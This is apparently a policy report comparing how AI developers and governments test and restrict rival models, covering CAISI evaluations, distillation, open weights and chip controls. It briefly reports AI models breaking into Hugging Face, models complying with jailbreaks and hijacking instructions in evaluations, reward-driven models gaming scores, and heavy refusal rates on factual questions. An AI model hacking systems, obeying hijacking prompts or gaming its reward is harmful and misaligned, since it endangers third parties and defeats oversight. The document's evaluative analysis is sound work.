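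He also argues that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". This is plausible because a model rewarded for high scores can learn to get them in ways its developer didn't intend. The limit would also slow progress less than it seems to. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast (35 to 75 per cent) as the best open-weight models did overall. Ivanov doubts that we can assume the same for closed models, but if it held for them, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress, and it would slow a developer that was good at reinforcement learning by less than that.

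### Which company each measure would stop first

We can't yet tell which company a common perplexity limit would stop first. Anthropic also measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable. If one company's code is repetitive and the other's is messy, equally good models might score 0.70 and 0.80, and a limit of 0.75 would stop only the company with repetitive code. Both companies could run the same open-weight model on their own code to learn how much the code affects the scores. It would be better still for an outside tester to measure every company's models on the same secret text.

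OpenAI's measure would have restricted OpenAI very little in the past. Mowshowitz reads its curve as showing little improvement in pretraining in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit slightly beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all the company's progress in that period. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Since GPT-5.3, however, OpenAI's pretraining has improved sharply. A limit anywhere in the range that worries Pachocki would probably restrict OpenAI's next models, and by publishing its scores the company showed competitors how far it had got. Both points count against the idea that OpenAI chose perplexity to avoid restricting itself.

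Kaplan would combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that Kaplan's post also brings up outside checks by embedded evaluators, which neither of OpenAI's essays mentions.

An index that combines several benchmarks is harder to game than any single score, but it gives the company that assembles it more choices. Anthropic's index includes both outside benchmarks and internal ones, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and competitors can't rerun the internal ones because they don't have them. If the index were used as a limit, it would first stop whichever company did best on the benchmarks Anthropic had selected, which could easily be Anthropic itself. Competitors would still be right to want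 a say in the selection, just as Anthropic would be if OpenAI's private code became the test for everyone.

### How the US government tests Chinese models

CAISI, the federal testing body, evaluates both American and Chinese models but publishes much more about the Chinese ones. This is partly because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. The plan is therefore an unequal rule as written.

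The first of these evaluations, in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The safety gap was wider. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task.

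CAISI reported that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. The result depends on which American model is compared, and it did not last. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and found it cheaper than the most competitive American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. An agency that only wanted to make Chinese models look bad would probably have left out that comparison.

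V4's apparent capability also depended heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own tests, it looked level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI says it committed to its tests in advance and did not select them by their results. The table gives some of the scores.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
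|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (translating programs; not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; mostly secret) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4 was close to the American models on well-known public tests but far behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which developers can't easily train for. One would expect this gap if its developer had prepared it for the public tests, deliberately or not. But outsiders can't check whether secret tests are fair.

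CAISI combines the tests using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ, and the probability of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then converts abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of success. On a task where V4 had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, but V4's scores in hacking and abstract reasoning each came from a single test. Those two tests therefore carried about two-fifths of the weight, and CAISI estimated the hacking score from a sample of the tasks. Eight months is a reasonable estimate of the lag, but a different weighting could change it.

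Later evaluations have been more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model performed about as well as GPT-5.2, a model about six months older. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai; without it, the model scored 5 to 10 per cent lower. But GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models, and it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working cyberattack.

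But the safeguard tests compared different things. CAISI tested the American models through their developers' online services, with the companies' extra filters switched on. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, which bypassed any filters in Z.ai's own service. CAISI acknowledges that testing through that service might have given different results. The comparison is fair if the aim is to find out what a criminal could get from each model, because a criminal can download GLM-5.2 too. It is a poor guide to which company runs its own service more carefully.

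For the capability tests, by contrast, CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. This choice seems right, and it made the American models look more dangerous than the versions on sale.

### What the government publishes about American models

In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Another test measured whether models could exploit flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models achieved the most serious outcome, full control over what the target runs, in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 achieved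 it in none.

The report doesn't name those American models. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives Kimi K3's score on the browser test as 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 for the American models. Two weeks earlier, the highest American score in the GLM-5.2 report was 57.2, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Although the two evaluations may have used slightly different settings, the average probably includes at least one model well ahead of Mythos Preview. The public therefore learned the weaker model's name and exact score, but not the names of the more dangerous models.

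Since September 2025 CAISI has published separate evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. These reports use American models as the standard of comparison. In NIST's list of the centre's publications, the latest report devoted to an American model appears to cover a joint test with Britain, from when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute.

CAISI tests American models before release under voluntary arrangements with their developers. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House completed a framework for such tests in August 2026 but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore can't tell which tests it includes or whether an American model with GLM-5.2's weaknesses would pass them.

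Private evaluations can have similar limits. Wu's *研究显示美企AI模型能力加速提升* (2026), written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that METR controlled the methods and conclusions of its 11-week study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. But Anthropic could refuse requests for information and redact the report, and METR's researchers thought the redactions removed most of the evidence they had found most useful. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, so it was more open than a company that refused, though Z.ai has no comparable power over what CAISI publishes about GLM-5.2.

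### Whether the difference is fair

There are good reasons to publish more about open-weight models than about closed ones. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so users need to know about its flaws. Anyone can run the same tests, so publication gives attackers little that they couldn't discover themselves. Testing a closed model before release is more useful if the developer cooperates and fixes what the testers find, and a company might stop volunteering if CAISI published every weakness.

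Chinese models also raise concerns that American ones may not. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, that much of this use is hard to track, and that the models may behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations don't detect. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, argues that neither banning Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests. Testing them is an obvious middle course.

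These reasons don't fully justify the present arrangement. The argument from openness applies equally to American open-weight models. CAISI did test one of these, OpenAI's gpt-oss, in 2025, but only as a comparison for DeepSeek. Danger is an even weaker reason for focusing on Chinese models, since by CAISI's own figures the American models are much better at hacking. A business choosing between GLM-5.2 and a closed American model also needs to know the weaknesses of both.

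The government has also used the results to promote American products. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the DeepSeek report made clear that "American AI dominates", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's measurements are better than Lutnick's use of them, but a reader who sees only evaluations of Chinese models, released by a department that promotes American ones, can't tell how often American models fail similar tests.

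If a Chinese ministry published named reports on GPT and Claude while keeping its findings on Chinese models confidential, American developers would probably accept the tests themselves, but they would object to the omission of the Chinese results. CAISI could meet that objection without weakening its work on Chinese models by publishing the same short table of scores for every frontier model at release, whoever made it. It could still withhold the details of specific vulnerabilities for every model. CAISI already has many of the American scores because it needs them for its comparisons.

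### When rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the other could study the underlying models.

Each company found both strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic reported that o3 was as well aligned as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, such as planning attacks. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's rules when a user tried to override them, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini on its jailbreak tests. In a test of factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per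 cent of the time, so they made fewer false statements than OpenAI's models, which answered more often. Whether this counts as a strength depends on how refusals are scored.

A finding that favours a rival is more credible than one that favours the tester, so Anthropic's praise of o3 is fairly good evidence. The other results are harder to interpret because a company usually writes tests for faults it has already seen in its own models, and it has often trained those faults away by the time it tests anyone else's. This gives its own models an advantage, even if nobody intended one. OpenAI said the exercise did not aim for exact like-for-like comparisons, partly because each company knows its own models much better than the other's.

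Mutual testing also depends on the consent of the company being tested. Early that August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, although Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Companies that test each other may also hold back criticism, since either can refuse to repeat the exercise. Pachocki's idea that developers should check each other's safety claims as part of a common limit would be stronger if the agreement set the tests in advance and required both sides to publish the results.

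### Safety rankings and AI judges

Most published comparisons come from one company acting alone, and its own models often do well. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it as significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Z.ai published no results for cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, and omissions like these can mislead readers even if every published number is correct.

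American developers also publish rankings that favour their own models. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model probes another for bad behaviour and a third scores the conversation. In Anthropic's pilot with 14 models, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least risky, narrowly ahead of GPT-5. Sonnet 4.5 may well have deserved first place, but Anthropic chose the scenarios and the definition of bad behaviour. It published the tool, so others could change both and check whether the ranking held.

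Another problem is that an AI model used as the judge may favour its own writing. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared AI verdicts with human ones. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than human judges did, and an early Claude model gave its own a win rate about 25 points higher, while GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. They had too little data to be sure that this was bias. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found stronger evidence using summaries of news articles. When they trained models to recognise their own summaries better, the models' preference for those summaries grew roughly in proportion.

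Part of the explanation may be familiarity. Wataoka and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that AI judges overrated text that was predictable to them (low in perplexity), whoever had written it. A model's own writing tends to be predictable to that model, so it tends to overrate it. Unlike people's loyalty to their own group, this bias doesn't require the judge to know whose text it is reading, so hiding the authors' names would not solve the problem.

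Some of the preference is justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen et al., 2025) used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and found that stronger models preferred their own answers largely because those answers were more often right. But when a judge's own answer was wrong, it still tended to favour that answer. All four studies used models that are now old, so the sizes of these effects may have changed. A developer that uses its own model as a judge should still show that another judge gives similar results.

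In November 2025, Anthropic compared how even-handedly six models, two of its own and four from rivals, handled political requests. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 scored 96, Anthropic's Opus 4.1 scored 95 and Sonnet 4.5 itself scored 94. GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic also had GPT-5 judge a sample of the answers, and the two judges agreed on 92 per cent of them. That is good evidence that Llama 4 really did worse, but it doesn't settle the order of the top four, whose scores are within three points of each other, because the judges disagreed on 8 per cent of the sample.

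CAISI also uses AI graders, including to count how often GLM-5.2 complied with malicious requests. Self-preference is probably less of a problem there, because whether a model gave the instructions or refused is less open to judgment than which of two answers is better. A second grader from a different developer would still be a worthwhile and inexpensive check, particularly when the government is comparing its own country's models with a rival's.

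## Proposals to restrict rivals' open-weight models and distillation

A government worried about a foreign AI model can publish test results and let customers decide, or restrict the model. American developers have asked for restrictions on Chinese models and on distillation, which helps Chinese developers catch up cheaply. These restrictions might keep dangerous models out of circulation, but they would also protect American developers from competitors that charge much less.

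### What OpenAI asked for in March 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an inexpensive open-weight model that was about as good as several leading American ones. Two months later OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the national AI Action Plan. In the submission, signed by Lehane (2025), the company asked for fewer legal limits on American developers and more on Chinese ones.

| Subject | American developers | Chinese developers |
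|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | Voluntary cooperation with the federal government, and relief from state laws on frontier models for companies that take part | Federal tests of foreign models for back doors and malign influence |
| **Training data** | Freedom to train on copyrighted work | No proposal, because OpenAI assumed they would use the data whatever the law said |
| **Markets** | Government help in winning customers abroad | A ban on some or all Chinese models in the data centres of friendly countries |

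OpenAI suggested to the government that security requirements for data centres in "Tier I" countries could include a ban on Chinese equipment and models "that violate user privacy and create security risks". These countries, mainly American allies, would get the easiest access to American chips. SiliconANGLE (2025) described the request more broadly, reporting that OpenAI had asked the government to consider banning the models of DeepSeek and other Chinese companies.

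That phrase could describe all Chinese models or only the faulty ones. On the first reading, the ban treats models unequally based on nationality. If only the faulty ones are meant, OpenAI had no need to mention nationality, since an American model with the same faults would be just as unsafe.

The privacy argument is also much stronger for DeepSeek's own app than for its open-weight models. Chinese law can force DeepSeek to hand over its users' data, but a company that runs the downloaded model on its own servers doesn't send DeepSeek any. OpenAI's other worry, that the Chinese government could make DeepSeek build in harmful behaviour, does apply to downloaded models.

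OpenAI justified relief from state laws by arguing that states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. If so, enforcement would be unequal, but exempting American companies would leave no company bound by the laws. A state could instead apply the same duties to any company that sells or hosts a frontier model there. OpenAI's submission cited California's SB 1047 as an example of a burdensome law, though the governor had already vetoed it.

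Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observes that OpenAI and Meta both used DeepSeek's success to argue for policies they already wanted. This suggests that DeepSeek was not their reason for wanting the policies, though it doesn't make the policies wrong.

### The dispute of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models in several areas, and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. Many American companies were already using Chinese models to save money, and some officials in Washington wanted to stop this.

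The administration had considered this a year earlier, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). One option was to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to access their models. Another was to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. The liability rule would have given these hosts a reason to be careful about security, but it would not have applied to hosts of equally insecure American models. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked these plans, and some of those officials had left by 2026.

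In July the White House was considering sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese AI developers, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The newspaper, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta reportedly worried that the two companies would succeed and lock in their market position.

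On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding the letter. The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir, and none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI and Google joined the following weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, SpaceX and Cohere, but not Anthropic.

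Most of the early signatories had something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, so it benefits when there are as many models as possible. Microsoft rents out the computers that customers run models on, Meta has published its own models, and start-ups pay less when they can choose among free ones. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) concludes that how a company makes money helps predict its position.

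OpenAI and Google don't fit this pattern because they sell mostly closed models, but they gave up little by signing. The letter doesn't mention China, so OpenAI could sign it and still want sanctions against Moonshot. OpenAI had also told the White House in 2025 that the country needed both open and closed models.

Amodei explains in Anthropic's statement on open-weight models why the company had not signed. He says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thinks that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer, because it would not stop terrorists or hostile armies from using them. He writes that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal".

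He supports three other measures: keeping advanced chips from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agrees with the letter that open weights strengthen competition, but disputes its claims that they make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers.

Amodei's denial is hard to reconcile with every press report. An anonymous source told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. The source did not name the companies, so the denial may be true. The New York Times report is easier to reconcile with it, because limits on chips and distillation also restrict Chinese rivals. Both limits would help Anthropic commercially, whatever its reasons for wanting them. Its support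 for mandatory testing is better evidence of good faith, because its own models would have to pass.

The administration backed off after the protests and turned to making American models more competitive. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation.

### How distillation works

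In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". The process has four main steps.

1. The developer collects questions in the areas where it wants the student to improve, such as programming.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the teacher's code to see whether it works.
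4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers, token by token.

The last step works like pretraining, but on text the teacher generated. Training raises the probability the student assigns to each of the teacher's tokens, and after many thousands of examples the student tends to produce answers similar to the teacher's, even for questions that were not in the training data.

Distillation can use a small number of examples. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them, which produced 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model.

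A teacher model's reasoning is especially valuable for distillation. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn describes an experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic reported in October 2026. A student model trained on Opus's full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on a standard programming test, while one given only summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 per cent. Developers can therefore make distillation less useful by hiding the reasoning, though the student with summaries still did well.

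A teacher model can also grade the student model's attempts at a task, with reinforcement learning rewarding the student for high grades. The student can then learn from its own attempts as well as from the teacher's answers.

### The accusations and the answers

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Anthropic has since published much more detailed accusations. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic named seven in September and attributed the largest reported campaign to Alibaba.

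| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Date of accusation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | more than 151 million, from May to July 2026 | September 2026 |

Alibaba's total is about nine times the other three combined. DeepSeek, the most famous of the four, accounts for less than 1 per cent of the February figure. But these numbers are a poor measure of how much each company learned. The Shanghai researchers needed only about 10,000 examples, and a company may make millions of useless requests.

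Anthropic says it identified the February culprits with high confidence from internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't examine this evidence. The Reuters investigation independently confirms that Chinese companies and universities train on the output of American models, but openly publishing a paper about doing so is very different from running thousands of fake accounts.

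In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's models (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)).

China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis, and that they were a double standard because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to be copies.

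The timing argument is weak. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The claim about American companies may be true, but the ministry didn't name any. Distilling a Chinese open-weight model also doesn't require a fake account if the model's licence allows it.

People still disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and no public experiment separates these causes.

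Anthropic has meanwhile acted against distillation without a new law. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic gave up revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, but a company might accept that cost simply to protect its lead. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that such defences, together with tighter chip rules, are delaying models including Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

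Anthropic wants other developers to adopt defences against distillation similar to its own, because one company's defences are less useful if distillers can switch to a competitor's model. That is a reasonable argument for cooperation. Anthropic is already doing what it recommends, unlike a developer that asks everyone for six months of testing but does none itself.

### Training on other people's text

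Critics see a double standard when AI companies train on books, articles and websites without asking the authors but restrict others from training on their models' output. According to Reuters, OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic restricts training a competing system without permission.

The two kinds of training have a lot in common. OpenAI told the White House that its models learn patterns and insights from the works they train on and don't reproduce them. This also fairly describes a student model, which learns to solve problems like the teacher's and doesn't store the teacher's answers for resale. If learning from a novelist's text in this way is legitimate, a developer needs a further reason to call learning from Claude's text theft.

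The best reason to treat distillation differently from collecting data on public websites is deception. Reading a public website is not comparable to opening thousands of accounts under false names after the owner has refused access. But AI companies have not always obtained their data properly either. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had found that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. By the same reasoning, distillation could be lawful even if opening the fake accounts was not.

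A developer can also point out that its customers agreed to its terms, whereas most writers never made a contract with an AI company. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because nobody offered writers a contract and OpenAI has opposed giving them an equivalent right. Although OpenAI's own terms in effect give it an opt-out, its 2025 submission criticised European rules that let copyright holders opt out of AI training, on the grounds that they make data less available.

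This part of OpenAI's position fails the role-reversal test. If OpenAI were a newspaper, it would presumably want the same control over its articles that it now claims over its models' answers. It could resolve the inconsistency by supporting an opt-out for writers or by dropping its claim over its models' answers.

A partial defence of opposing distillation while training on copyrighted work is that a distilled model can directly replace the model it was distilled from, while a chatbot trained on a novel is rarely a substitute for the novel. American courts consider harm to the original's market when they decide whether a use is fair. But a chatbot that summarises the news may well replace a newspaper for some readers, and newspapers are among those suing OpenAI.

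The terms apply to American customers as well as Chinese ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic are each bound by the other's. They still favour the leaders, because a small developer can learn much more from Claude than Anthropic can from the small developer's model. Any firm with a better product has this advantage, and it need not share its work with competitors. But presenting the restriction as a safety measure is a problem, because the terms cover careful competitors as well as reckless ones.

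Anthropic went further with Fable 5, which it planned to secretly limit when people used it to develop competing models. After AI researchers protested, Anthropic made the limits visible, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Hidden limits could have spoiled researchers' results, including those from safety research, without their knowledge. The change at least lets them know when to use another tool.

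The comparison with books therefore shows that using someone else's work doesn't by itself make distillation theft. It doesn't excuse fraud or address the safety objection, which has no parallel for books. A student model can acquire its teacher's ability to attack computers without the filters and monitoring that the developer applies to the teacher.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The argument for stricter rules on open weights is that mistakes are harder to correct after release. Suppose testers discover, a month after release, that a model will explain how to make a dangerous virus. If the model is closed, its developer can block those answers for every user the same day and check its logs for anyone who has already asked. If the weights are public, the developer can publish a corrected version, but people who want the dangerous one can keep using the old copy or retrain the corrected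 version until it stops refusing.

In its letter, Nvidia accepts most of this, including that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. Its main reply is that defenders need powerful models too, and an incident that same month is a good example. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It then used open models on its own computers.

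This is strong evidence that defenders sometimes need models that no outside company can switch off. It is weaker evidence for publishing the weights, since a developer could give trusted defenders a less restricted version, as Anthropic does with some of its cyber models. But the developer then decides who counts as trusted, and a small company under attack may not have time to apply for access.

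Defence is also easier in some fields than others. A software company can often fix a flaw within days and send the fix to all its users. Amodei worries that a capable model could help attackers turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. On that view, it could be reasonable to publish a model that is good at finding software flaws but not one equally good at designing pathogens.

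Another reply is that closed models are dangerous too. Hackers can steal their weights, users can get around their filters, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were closed. The letter adds that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. These are reasons to apply rules to closed models, but a published model would still be hard to recall.

Opponents of restrictions can also argue that one more open model adds little danger if a similar one is already available. That is often true, and a good reason not to ban a model that lags well behind others anyone can download. As a general rule, however, the argument has the same weakness as the competitor clauses in safety frameworks, because developers would use each release to justify another that is slightly more dangerous.

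Finally, restricting open models would greatly harm honest users. Researchers can examine and modify these models in ways that developers of closed models rarely allow. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to the Chinese ones would be a big problem for research (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). This harm is a reason to restrict only the models that are dangerous.

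### A rule based on danger

A fair rule would set one limit on danger and test every sufficiently capable model against it in the form people could use. Testers would leave a closed model's filters on, but they would test an open-weight model after experts had tried to retrain it and remove its safeguards, because its users can do the same.

Suppose a rule lets a model give real help with making a pathogen in no more than 1 per cent of attempts. Alder and Birch have equally capable models, and Cedar has a much weaker one.

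| Model and release | Success rate with safeguards | Success rate after retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, closed | 0.5% | Users cannot retrain it | Passes |
| Birch, open weights | 0.5% | 60% | Fails |
| Birch, closed | 0.5% | Users cannot retrain it | Passes |
| Cedar, open weights | 0.2% | 0.3% | Passes |

Birch could sell access to its model but could not publish the weights. Cedar could publish its weights because its model lacks the knowledge to be dangerous, even without safeguards. The results would be the same if Birch were American and Alder Chinese. If someone found a way to train open models so that retraining could not restore dangerous abilities, Birch could use it and publish too. Amodei mentions early research on such methods.

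A closed developer like Alder should also have to show that its security makes theft of its weights unlikely, because a thief could retrain them as easily as someone who downloads Birch's. A rule that tested open models without their safeguards but assumed that closed ones were secure would favour companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

This rule would still burden open-weight developers more, but for a reason that Alder would have to accept if it were in Birch's place. It is close to Amodei's proposal, which would use tests to determine whether open models are riskier. It would also supply a standard that was missing when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, during the July dispute, that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. The US had no detailed safety standards for its own models at the time.

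A model's country of origin would still matter in a few cases. A government can force a company under its control to hide a back door in a model, and ordinary tests may miss it. This is a good reason for both the United States and China to keep each other's models out of their power stations and military systems, but a much weaker reason to stop a start-up from using Kimi K3 to write advertisements.

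A rule on distillation could prohibit fake accounts and the evasion of access bans, whoever was responsible, and leave ordinary distillation to contracts and copyright law. The finished model would then be subject to the same safety test as any other. A model with dangerous abilities and inadequate safeguards would fail, whether its developer had copied those abilities or developed them independently.

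Enforcement against foreign developers is the hardest part. The US can stop American companies from hosting a model that fails testing, but it can't stop Moonshot from publishing the weights in China for anyone to download. Amodei concludes that testing would have to be global and that even the Chinese government would have to agree. China's agreement may be more plausible than it seems. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Xi Jinping's July speech called for AI to be open but also secure and controllable, and argues that China has not yet decided how to balance the two.

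## Export controls on chips and models

The United States can't stop Moonshot from publishing a model in China, but it can make the next one harder to train by limiting the chips Moonshot can buy or rent. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In June 2026 it used the same legal power to force Anthropic, an American developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models.

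### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods that need a licence for export to certain destinations. AI chips are listed by performance, mainly total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800.

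An exporter of a listed chip applies for a licence, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides with other agencies. Until January 2026, their default was to refuse licences to export chips like the H200 to China. They now consider such chips case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Compute Law Blog says this applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exports of faster chips to China remain largely blocked.

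A licence requires the exporter to certify that American customers have enough chips, an independent laboratory to test every shipment, and the buyer to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that the exported computing power may not exceed half of what the exporter's American customers receive. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also reports a 25 per cent tariff.

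Screening buyers plausibly makes military use less likely. The supply condition protects American buyers, including AI developers, and the tariff raises the price of an H200 without making it less dangerous. The cap on volume does little to preserve a lead. Suppose American companies have ten units of computing power and Chinese companies have one. If the Americans buy four more and the Chinese buy the permitted two, the ratio falls from 10 to 1 to less than 5 to 1.

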